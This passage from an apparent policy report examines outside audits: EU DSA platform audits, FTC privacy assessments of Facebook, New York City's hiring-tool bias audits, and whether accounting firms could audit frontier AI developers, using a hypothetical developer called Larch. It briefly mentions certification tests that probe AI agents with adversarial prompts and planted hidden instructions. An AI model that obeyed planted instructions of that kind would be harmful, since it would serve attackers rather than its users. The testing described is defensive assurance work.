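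*Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports a more positive view from a Commission official, who said in November 2024 that the first round was by and large a success, that the auditors had worked diligently, and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The Commission was still analysing the reports at the time and did not rule out acting on them. The official has a reason to praise a system the Commission designed, but the Commission also sees unredacted reports and deals with the companies directly, so this view deserves some weight.

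The fall in negative opinions, from 11% to 6%, seems to support the official. Companies improved most on some of the duties auditors had criticised. Negative opinions on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%, and those on the archive of advertisements from about 63% to 19%. KPMG, which sells the audits, also reports that platforms have hired compliance staff and that their boards pay more attention to the rules, though the DSA as a whole could have caused those changes.

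But the overall figures make the platforms look more compliant than they are. The three shares for single duties add up to 100% in each round, so KPMG has evidently left out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors judge 100 duties and give 11 negative opinions. If they decline to judge five of those 11 the next year, six of the remaining 95 opinions are negative, and the rate falls from 11% to about 6% without any platform changing anything. Something like this happened at X, where BDO reached no conclusion on duties that had received negative opinions from FTI. The second round also included four services that were new to the audits.

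Gentler auditing cannot be the whole explanation, because negative opinions became more common for some duties. Their share rose from 15% to 43% for telling people the outcome of their reports, and from none to 23% for giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in finding illegal content. Platforms most likely fixed a good number of specific, visible faults after auditors pointed them out, much as the official said. KPMG itself found limited evidence that the repairs to reporting systems would last.

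Self-correction is less evident on systemic risk. The board of national regulators reported in July 2026 that outsiders consistently found risks missing from the platforms' own assessments. An auditor who checks only how an assessment was carried out will miss those risks too.

Some auditors became harsher in the third round, which was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low", but its auditor, FTI, concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. This was the kind of judgement about results that critics had asked for, but FTI made it public only after the Commission had fined AliExpress over the same subject. The audit shows that an auditor can openly agree with the regulator, but it is weaker evidence that an auditor would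 have found the problem first.

FTI's opinion on Pornhub is more impressive. Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits the site, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub did not change its policy in the year after the first finding, but anyone can now read an independent opinion that the policy breaks the law.

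FTI issued the harsh opinions on X, Pornhub and AliExpress. Its clients may comply less than other companies, as Holznagel suggests X might. But the pattern also fits the simpler explanation that audit firms differ in how willing they are to reach a negative judgement. If so, a platform can influence its result by choosing its auditor.

Clearer rules may also help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors online. Most platforms now compare their own measures with them, so auditors no longer have to invent a standard for that duty. But KPMG, which had these guidelines when it audited TikTok in 2026, gave no opinion on how well TikTok protects minors, because regulators were investigating it.

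## Privacy and hiring audits in the United States

US authorities ordered outside checks on technology companies long before any state required them for AI developers. Since the early 2010s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has made Google and Facebook undergo regular privacy assessments. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Neither requirement has reliably led to enforcement, though the reasons differ. New York often could not tell which employers needed an audit, a problem the FTC did not have because it knew exactly which companies owed it a report.

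### What the FTC's privacy assessments checked

The FTC settled privacy cases against Google and Facebook with orders that required each company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

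The orders required less than that. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the public versions of the assessments. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, notes that each program only had to be "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. The orders did not clearly define "assessment". Both companies chose an attestation, so the assessors checked management's claims about the program.

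According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?*, an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, while an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself. Both are audits in the broader sense, but a company that writes its own criteria can leave out its weaknesses. The two can also differ in how deeply they test. In an example Gray quotes from a security expert, an assessor checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up access with a weak password.

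Accountants already had a detailed set of privacy principles, with examples of suitable controls. Google and Facebook used their own lists instead. Google's list had seven points, including a written privacy program, employees who worked on it, and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its staff. The public version of Google's first assessment was 22 pages long and covered the whole company, from email to self-driving cars.

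Gray calls management's claims "conclusory hearsay". This is a little unfair to the accountants, because an attestation requires evidence and the assessors did test controls. But a "test" could consist of asking employees whether management's claim was true, and readers could not tell how many tests were of this kind. Gray accepts that a well-designed, detailed attestation would look much like an audit. Her stronger criticism is that most FTC privacy cases come from problems that companies overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and that an assessor who starts from management's list of risks will rarely find these problems.

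Gray found no sign that the assessors had traced where users' data went, checked whether users understood what they had agreed to, or compared the companies' conduct with promises made outside their privacy policies. Google's first assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating its tracking of Safari users, but the public version did not mention the case. Gray could read only redacted copies, so some of the missing work may appear in the full reports.

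### PwC's assessment and Cambridge Analytica

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's program, which consisted of nine claims by management and 61 supporting controls, according to Facebook's letter to the FTC (2015). PwC's report for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, quoted by CBS News, found the controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy.

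In 2014, an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on Facebook users, and its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. EPIC, a privacy group, says up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook executives learned of the sale in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed, and did not tell the affected users at the time.

Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) places the collection in 2014, within PwC's previous assessment period. EPIC dates it from 2014 to 2016, which would put some of it in the later period. Engadget also notes that Facebook's rules still allowed the collection in 2014, so an assessor who checked only whether Facebook followed its own rules could have found nothing wrong with it. The sale did break Facebook's rules, but it happened outside the company, where PwC would have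 seen it only by checking what developers did with the data.

PwC's favourable report is harder to defend when it comes to events after December 2015. CBS News could not tell from the public version whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale. Either PwC relied on a client that had withheld the most important fact of the period, or it knew about the sale and still judged the controls effective.

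PwC could have looked for problems without knowing about the sale. Gray cites a former Facebook employee who told *The Guardian* that he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade executives to use the company's contractual right to audit outside developers. An assessor who asked for a list of those audits would have learned whether Facebook was using that right.

### The FTC noticed a gap

In June 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its latest assessment had covered each company that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC said the assessment excluded Facebook-owned businesses that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls, because the order required a privacy program only for Facebook itself. PwC also offered to speak to the FTC directly.

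The FTC said in an email obtained by EPIC (2018) that PwC's report "does not demonstrate whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". It raised the same subject after the 2017 assessment. Facebook replied that it had added a control for acquisitions and that PwC had tested it. PwC wrote in a letter, again addressed to Facebook, that Facebook's description matched the controls in the report and that it had tested those controls.

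Gray thinks the FTC could have insisted on revised assessments. In 2017 it accused another company, Upromise, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope", and the resulting order let the FTC approve the scope of later assessments in advance. But the FTC is small. The US health department hired KPMG to develop detailed procedures for privacy audits, and Gray doubts that the FTC could afford to do the same without extra money from Congress. To seek penalties for breaking such an order, the FTC also generally has to go through the Justice Department, which takes control of the case.

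A favourable assessment can become an argument against enforcement, much as some judges accepted employers' grievance procedures as evidence of fairness. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented when the FTC took action against LifeLock, an identity protection company. As Gray summarises her view, the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

### What the new Facebook order changed

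After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020. The order addressed several of the weaknesses in the old assessments:

- The FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of independent Facebook directors had to approve the assessor.
- The assessor had to identify "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy program.
- Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch.
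- Facebook had to monitor outside developers, with tests or audits at least once a year, and cut off those who would not certify how they used people's data.
- Executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and every year, according to Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020).

The consulting firm Protiviti became the assessor and wrote a report of more than 230 pages on the first six months. In a covering letter, Facebook (2021) stressed Protiviti's finding that the company had put in place "the key foundational elements necessary for an effective program". Protiviti also found "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The two findings are compatible, because an early assessment of a rebuilt program was bound to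 find unfinished work. But unlike PwC, which had given a favourable opinion, Protiviti told the FTC about serious problems.

The public learned much less. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the released version of the assessment omitted even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed. Outsiders could not judge how serious the gaps were or how thoroughly Protiviti had looked for them.

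### From the assessor's findings to the courts

In May 2023, 22 months after receiving the first report, the FTC required Meta, as Facebook's parent company was now called, to show why the FTC should not tighten the order. Bedoya (2023) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the action rested partly on the assessor's findings that Facebook had not complied with the requirements of its privacy program. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. It also proposed to bar new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

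A Facebook engineer, rather than an assessor, found one of the problems in the case. In 2018 Facebook had promised to stop sending people's non-public data to apps they had not used for about three months. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, the engineer found a coding error in June 2020 that let some of these apps keep receiving the data. Facebook told the FTC 13 days later. Protiviti did not miss the error, because the engineer found it before the period that Protiviti first assessed. But Facebook had made the promise publicly, in blog posts and its data policy, and Gray had complained in 2018 that assessors did not seem to check such promises.

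Meta denies breaking the order. In a heavily redacted 847-page response, Meta (2024) argued that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement for its privacy program. It also disputes the FTC's power to change the settlement. The FTC decided in January 2025 that it had this power, but in May an appeals court let Meta pursue its challenge in a lower court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking the lower court to let the FTC proceed. Meta's lawyer has told the judge that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

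The new order therefore fixed only part of the problem. The assessor reported serious weaknesses and the FTC acted on them, but nearly five years after the first report, the FTC and Meta were still arguing about the agency's authority. The assessments may still have improved Meta's conduct. Protiviti credited the company with "extensive investments" in privacy, and Facebook said it had made several improvements during the first assessment. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot measure how much users gained.

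Twenty-nine US states have since tried another arrangement in a settlement with Meta over alleged harms to children, which a judge approved in August 2026. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an auditor, who will publish summaries and review Meta's plans to fix serious failures, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026) adds that the auditor will be able to communicate directly with the state attorneys general, which should prevent a repeat of PwC's letters to its client. It is too early to know how well this will work. The settlement also includes about $459 million for the states' remaining Cambridge Analytica claims, 12 years after the app collected the data.

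### How New York City measures bias in hiring tools

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores job applications, must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

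The main measure is the impact ratio, which auditors calculate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio of 1 means a group did as well as the most successful group. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

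Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 400 women in a year and recommends some of them for interviews.

| Period | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 100 of 250 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.63 |
| July to December | 100 of 250 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.88 |
| Whole year | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.75 |

Over the whole year, women's ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning level. An audit of only the second half of the year would give 0.88. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law does not stop an audit from excluding certain periods if the published summary discloses the choice. A job applicant who read only the ratio could easily miss the exclusion.

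The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 with enough applicants, while a low ratio might reflect real differences in the qualifications that a job requires. An auditor would need other evidence to distinguish these cases. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Gemma Galdon Clavell and Rubén González Sendino also identify problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups the audits include. Both work at Eticas, a company that makes legal compliance software.

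### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Unlike the FTC's order, which clearly applied to Facebook, New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to make the first judgement about whether they need an audit. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters look at a score and then read the application may decide that the tool is not covered. An outsider could not prove otherwise without knowing how the recruiters actually make decisions.

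In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to job applicants from 13, or about 3%.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided their tools were outside the law's definition. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 published audits would mean that 90% complied with the duty to publish, but if 200 did, only 9% complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law or that it had no duty to publish.

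The published audits may also be an unusually favourable sample. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have performed that well, but an employer with worse results could have decided that the law did not apply to its tool, or stopped using the tool before it had to publish anything.

This should be less of a problem for Illinois's AI safety audits, because the state's law relies on numerical thresholds. Officials may still need a company's records to check its computing power, but they will not have to work out how thousands of recruiters use a score.

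### The state's auditors found what the city had missed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

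The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the comptroller, like Wright and colleagues, was uncertain which tools the law covers. One company could also account for more than one instance, so the figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Even so, the gap suggests that the city was missing problems that a more careful reviewer could find.

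Complaints could not make up for weak reviews, because applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them. An employer that hides its tool is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that publishes an audit with a poor result. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

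An employer that decides it needs no audit never hires an auditor, so better auditors would not have solved this problem. The city would have to look for covered tools itself, for example by asking employers which software they use and how recruiters use the results. That takes staff who understand both hiring and software, and the inaccurate reviews suggest the city had too little of that expertise.

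The city has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms have warned employers to expect stricter enforcement, but these predictions are not evidence that it has begun. Illinois regulates AI in hiring more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A rejected applicant there can challenge the discrimination itself, whether or not the employer commissioned an audit.

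New York City also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the researchers also count the employers that use tools covered by Local Law 144, the city will finally be able to estimate how many audits are missing.

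## Whether accounting firms can assess frontier AI developers

Accounting firms carried out most of the first DSA audits, and PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program. This makes them obvious candidates for the safety audits that Illinois will require from 2028. No accounting firm appears to have published an audit of whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework, so evidence on whether they could do this well comes from the smaller AI jobs they do now, the standards they must follow and their record in auditing companies' accounts.

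### The AI work that accounting firms do now

Accounting firms already examine AI companies' security controls for SOC 2 reports, and some certify AI management systems under ISO 42001. They also check particular AI products. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, reported that PwC's British firm was testing clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. Deloitte, EY and PwC, three of the four largest accounting firms, were preparing to sell broader "AI assurance". Buyers could not assume much from that label, because some providers gave only light advice or checked compliance with a single law.

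Pragasen Morgan, a technology risk partner at EY in Britain, said in the same article that neither EY nor the other Big Four firms were ready to give "complete assurance" over an AI model. His reasons were that models change over time and may react differently to the same situation, and that a firm could face large claims if an AI product it had vouched for went wrong.

No auditor offers complete assurance, since even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error. But Morgan's reasons also count against giving reasonable assurance that a model is safe. They count much less against an opinion on what a developer did last year, because the record of an approval stays the same when the model changes. EY could doubt that anyone can vouch for Larch's model and still check whether Larch's safety committee approved it.

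The firms have expanded these services since Morgan spoke. In August 2026, Deloitte (2026) advertised help with AI governance, risk assessments, model validation and security reports, and promised to assess what clients' AI "actually does". Most of these services were for companies that use AI, and the advertisement doesn't show how well Deloitte does the work.

### AIUC-1 and the certification of AI agents

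AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, goes further than SOC 2 or ISO 42001 because it combines evidence from an accounting firm with tests of how the agent behaves. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

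Sensiba (2026), one of the first accounting firms accredited to do this work, says that the accounting firm reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. AIUC also issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm to join the scheme. Before AIUC gave Sensiba full accreditation, it watched the firm audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service.

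KPMG had one of its own agents certified in August 2026. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent underwent more than 900 tests, including tests for false answers, unsafe content and hidden instructions planted by attackers. KPMG did not publish how many it failed. Even if the agent passed every test, that would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 0.33% (3 ÷ 900), assuming the tests were independent and typical of real use. If AIUC had divided the tests equally among four kinds of failure, the limit for each kind would be about 1.3%.

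In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

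AIUC owns the standard in this scheme, accredits the accounting firms, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents, which gives it a reason to test carefully, because it could lose money if an agent it insured caused damage. But if a customer buys a certificate without insurance, AIUC earns the fee and bears none of the losses. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor in AIUC, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Many companies build agents on models from Anthropic or its rivals, so AIUC may have to judge products that compete with Anthropic's.

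AIUC-1's main limitation for assessing frontier developers is that it covers an agent rather than the company that trained the agent's underlying model. A customer service agent built on Larch's model could pass every AIUC-1 test even if Larch had never tested the model for biological risk.

### What an accountant must understand before signing

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for this kind of work, the partner who signs the report needs auditing skills developed through extensive training and practice, and must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. An accountant who knows nothing about biology tests therefore cannot meet the standard simply by hiring a biologist.

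The IAASB lets auditors use specialists but requires an auditor who does so to:

- evaluate whether the specialist is competent, capable and objective, and ask an outside specialist about any interests or relationships that might cause bias;
- understand the specialist's field well enough for the purpose;
- agree with the specialist on the nature, scope and objectives of the work;
- judge whether the finished work is adequate for the audit.

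The partner should be able to ask who wrote the questions and when, whether the testers switched off the filter, how many attempts the model had, and why the danger threshold is a score of 60, but does not need to be able to design a biology test. At Larch, asking when the questions were written would have exposed the problem. A partner who checked only the biologist's qualifications and the arithmetic would have accepted the score of 58.

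Financial auditors already rely on specialists such as actuaries and property valuers, whose recognised qualifications and accepted methods give auditors some basis for judging their work. AI evaluation has far fewer recognised qualifications and accepted methods. In January 2026, the IAASB published amendments to reflect new ethics rules that help accountants decide whether an outside expert is competent and objective enough to use (IAASB, 2026). An accountant who wanted METR's help with an audit of Anthropic would have to consider whether METR's need for continued access to Anthropic's models affects its objectivity.

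Specialists can also disagree. If the auditor's biologist called the questions outdated and Larch's scientist defended them, the IAASB would require the auditor to work out what further checks could resolve the conflict. If the auditor still could not tell who was right, and the point mattered to the conclusion, the auditor would have to issue a qualified conclusion or decline to give one.

If Larch's proposed contract limited access so severely that the firm expected to issue a disclaimer, the rules would also bar the firm from accepting the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law required it to accept. A developer that offered too little access could therefore struggle to find a reputable firm.

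American accountants may also measure a subject themselves, without the client first making a claim about it. The AICPA introduced this option partly for companies that lack the expertise to measure something new and complex, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). But a frontier developer like Larch knows far more about testing its models than an accounting firm does. The option could still be useful, because Larch could not steer the audit by choosing a convenient claim, as Facebook did with the claims that PwC assessed. However, the auditor would need even more AI expertise.

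### Dividing up one safety promise

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability without sufficient safeguards. This promise illustrates how much of an audit an accountant could do alone.

| Part of the promise | What an accountant can verify | What needs AI or biology expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model's capability | Staff ran the tests before deployment, on the model that customers received, and reported the scores correctly | Whether the tests could have revealed the danger |
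| Staff compare the result with the threshold | Someone recorded the comparison and followed the written rule | Whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model did its best |
| Safeguards protect the model | The safeguards were switched on by the release date and stayed on | Whether skilled attackers can get past them |
| An internal group reviews the reports | Members received the full reports in time, and someone recorded any objections | Whether the reports missed an obvious weakness |
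| Leaders approve the release | The right people approved it before deployment | Whether the evidence justified their decision |
| Staff record exceptions | Every deployed model has an approval or a recorded exception | Whether a small change to a model created a new danger |

The accountant's part of the work is valuable, particularly when a developer has reason to hide something. Accountants routinely check whether a list is complete by comparing it with records that someone else keeps for another purpose. At Larch, an accountant could use the computing bills to identify every model that ran on the company's servers, then match each one with an approval. If there were 37 models and the safety committee had approved only 35, the accountant would find the two unapproved models without knowing any biology. An AI evaluator who tested only the models Larch provided would not learn about those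 two if Larch withheld them.

Accountants also know how to follow a single transaction from beginning to end. Albert Malikov, whose company builds AI agents for finance departments, said at the ICAEW event that existing software can show a user's whole chain of interactions with a model. An auditor could use such a tool to check a random sample of days and see whether Larch's filter was working on them.

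But all of these checks could succeed even if the model were dangerous, as they would have for the model that scored 58. An accounting firm could truthfully report that Larch had followed its procedures, and many readers would take this to mean the model was safe. To prevent this mistake, the firm would have to state prominently that it had formed no opinion on whether the test or the filter was any good.

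AI experts cannot always answer those questions either. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Evaluations are less accurate for a whole system or several agents working together than for a single model, because more things can affect the result. Even if a firm hired the best evaluators available, it might still be unable to give reasonable assurance about a safeguard.

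### How often inspectors find faults in financial audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of American public companies and inspects a sample of their work. The most serious of its common findings is that a firm did not gather enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. The table shows how often inspectors made this finding at the six largest firms, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

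| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages do not represent all of the firms' audits, because the PCAOB mostly selects audits it considers risky. PCAOB (2026) also cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The accounts can be correct even if the auditor gathered too little evidence to support that conclusion.

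The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY attributes its own improvement to $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier progress would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the drop to 8%. It suggests that the inspection process may explain the difference. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut the board's budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had done so successfully.

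The author admits that this is speculation. The firms had been improving for two years before the sudden drop, and the timing could have an innocent explanation. But the inspectors were under so much pressure that it is hard to judge how much the firms improved. Progress of this kind can also reverse. The Big Four's rate was also 12% in 2020 before it rose to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

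Smaller and more specialised audits have a worse record. The PCAOB reported deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 across firms of all sizes, down from 46% the year before. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in 2025 the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected.

Accounting firms often gathered too little evidence even on revenue and inventory, which they have examined for generations, so they will probably make more mistakes when they begin to audit safety frameworks. The figures also differ widely between firms, so a well-known name does not guarantee a good audit. But nobody publishes comparable figures for AI evaluators, so outsiders have no systematic way to tell whether their work is better than the accountants' or much worse.

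### Wirecard, Silicon Valley Bank and other failures

The rate of faults found in inspections measures ordinary faults, but the worst failures of financial audits involved clients that lied or risks that the audit was never meant to judge. An AI developer could also lie to its auditor or have risks that the audit doesn't cover.

Wirecard, a German payments company and EY client, collapsed in 2020 after a fraud of about $2 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Joe Howie, a former EY partner, who says the firm ignored repeated warnings about its clients. He also alleges that a Wirecard executive offered an EY investigator a bribe. EY has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Howie had no first-hand knowledge of fraud at any client. Since Wirecard and other scandals, EY has changed how it confirms cash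 balances, started paying attention to reports by investors who bet against its clients, and assigned fraud specialists to some audits.

An AI auditor would need the same suspicion. If Larch altered its release logs, it might also have altered its emails, so checking the logs only against those emails might not expose the forgery. Accountants have experience of seeking outside confirmation, but they don't often catch fraud. Auditors uncover 3% of corporate frauds, according to figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that Bloomberg Tax cites. The figure excludes any frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred.

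Part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank was the audit's scope. KPMG gave the bank a clean opinion weeks before it failed in 2023. Democrats on a US Senate subcommittee later accused KPMG of "willful blindness" to warning signs. KPMG replied that auditors do not have to evaluate their clients' business strategies. A bank's accounts can be accurate while its strategy is reckless, just as Larch can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. But the senators also found signs of pressure to please the client. While the bank was considering a new auditor, KPMG told the bank it would consider sponsoring a cycling team that the bank supported.

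In September 2025 First Brands, a supplier of car parts, collapsed with more than $10 billion in debt that its financial arrangements had masked. Its auditor, BDO, had given it a clean opinion six months earlier. BDO says it did not know about the arrangements and that auditors struggle to detect fraud when managers conceal it. Bloomberg Tax reports criticism of BDO but mentions no penalty.

When regulators punish auditors, the fines can be small. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl. That is less than Brundage and colleagues expect one moderate-assurance audit of a frontier developer to cost. Total penalties against auditors fell by 66% in 2025, to $17.9 million, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*. Private lawsuits may worry the firms more. EY's German firm was still fighting claims over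 Wirecard five years after the company collapsed.

These cases are a poor guide to how often audits fail, because nobody reports on the thousands of audits where nothing went wrong. They are better evidence of where an AI audit would be weak. A company determined to lie can deceive its auditor, and an auditor can give an accurate opinion that doesn't cover the danger people care about most.

### What sustainability audits can and cannot show

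Accounting firms have moved into a technical field before. Many now check companies' reports on pollution, energy use and working conditions, a job that engineers and environmental consultants also do. Kissin reports that the firms hope AI assurance will bring similar profits. In February 2026 the AICPA's standard-setting board voted to seek comments on proposed attestation standards covering sustainability and other emerging subjects (AICPA, 2026).

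Accounting firms evidently can sell audits of unfamiliar subjects and write standards for them, but this does not show that they judge a factory's emissions as well as an engineer would. A fair comparison would give accountants and engineers the same emissions reports, some with planted errors, and count the errors each group missed. The result would apply only partly to AI, because engineers can measure emissions with established instruments, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure a model's danger.

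### The firms' business with AI companies

EY audits the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and also carried out YouTube's DSA audit. Its knowledge of the company would help if it ever audited Google's safety framework. But if the result displeased Google, EY would have much more to lose than the fee for that one audit.

Firms that sell advice alongside audits have another conflict of interest. Deloitte offers to work with "leading technology providers and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies) to build controls into AI products from the start. If Deloitte examined controls it had helped design, it would be judging its own work. Illinois does not forbid this, although professional independence rules might.

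A firm could also depend on a developer without selling it anything. Suppose a firm earns $200 million a year by helping banks and hospitals install Larch's models, and would earn $2 million for auditing Larch. If a harsh audit made those customers nervous and cut the consulting income by 1%, the firm would lose as much as the audit paid. Because the consulting income comes from banks and hospitals, a rule that covered only dealings between the firm and Larch might miss it. An auditor of a frontier developer should therefore disclose all income it earns from work with that developer's products.

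At the ICAEW event, Franki Hackett warned that a few companies might dominate the market for the large models that other products are built on, and reminded auditors that a lack of competition can threaten independence. If every large accounting firm uses and recommends the same three or four developers' models, none of the firms will be fully independent of those developers.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is an extreme example of such ties, though Accenture is a consulting firm rather than an accounting firm. The two companies have each committed at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluating AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, which is very close to auditing. Accenture also plans to do such work for other developers.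 The money could produce many more skilled evaluators, but the shared project gives Accenture strong reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

### What accounting firms do better than evaluators

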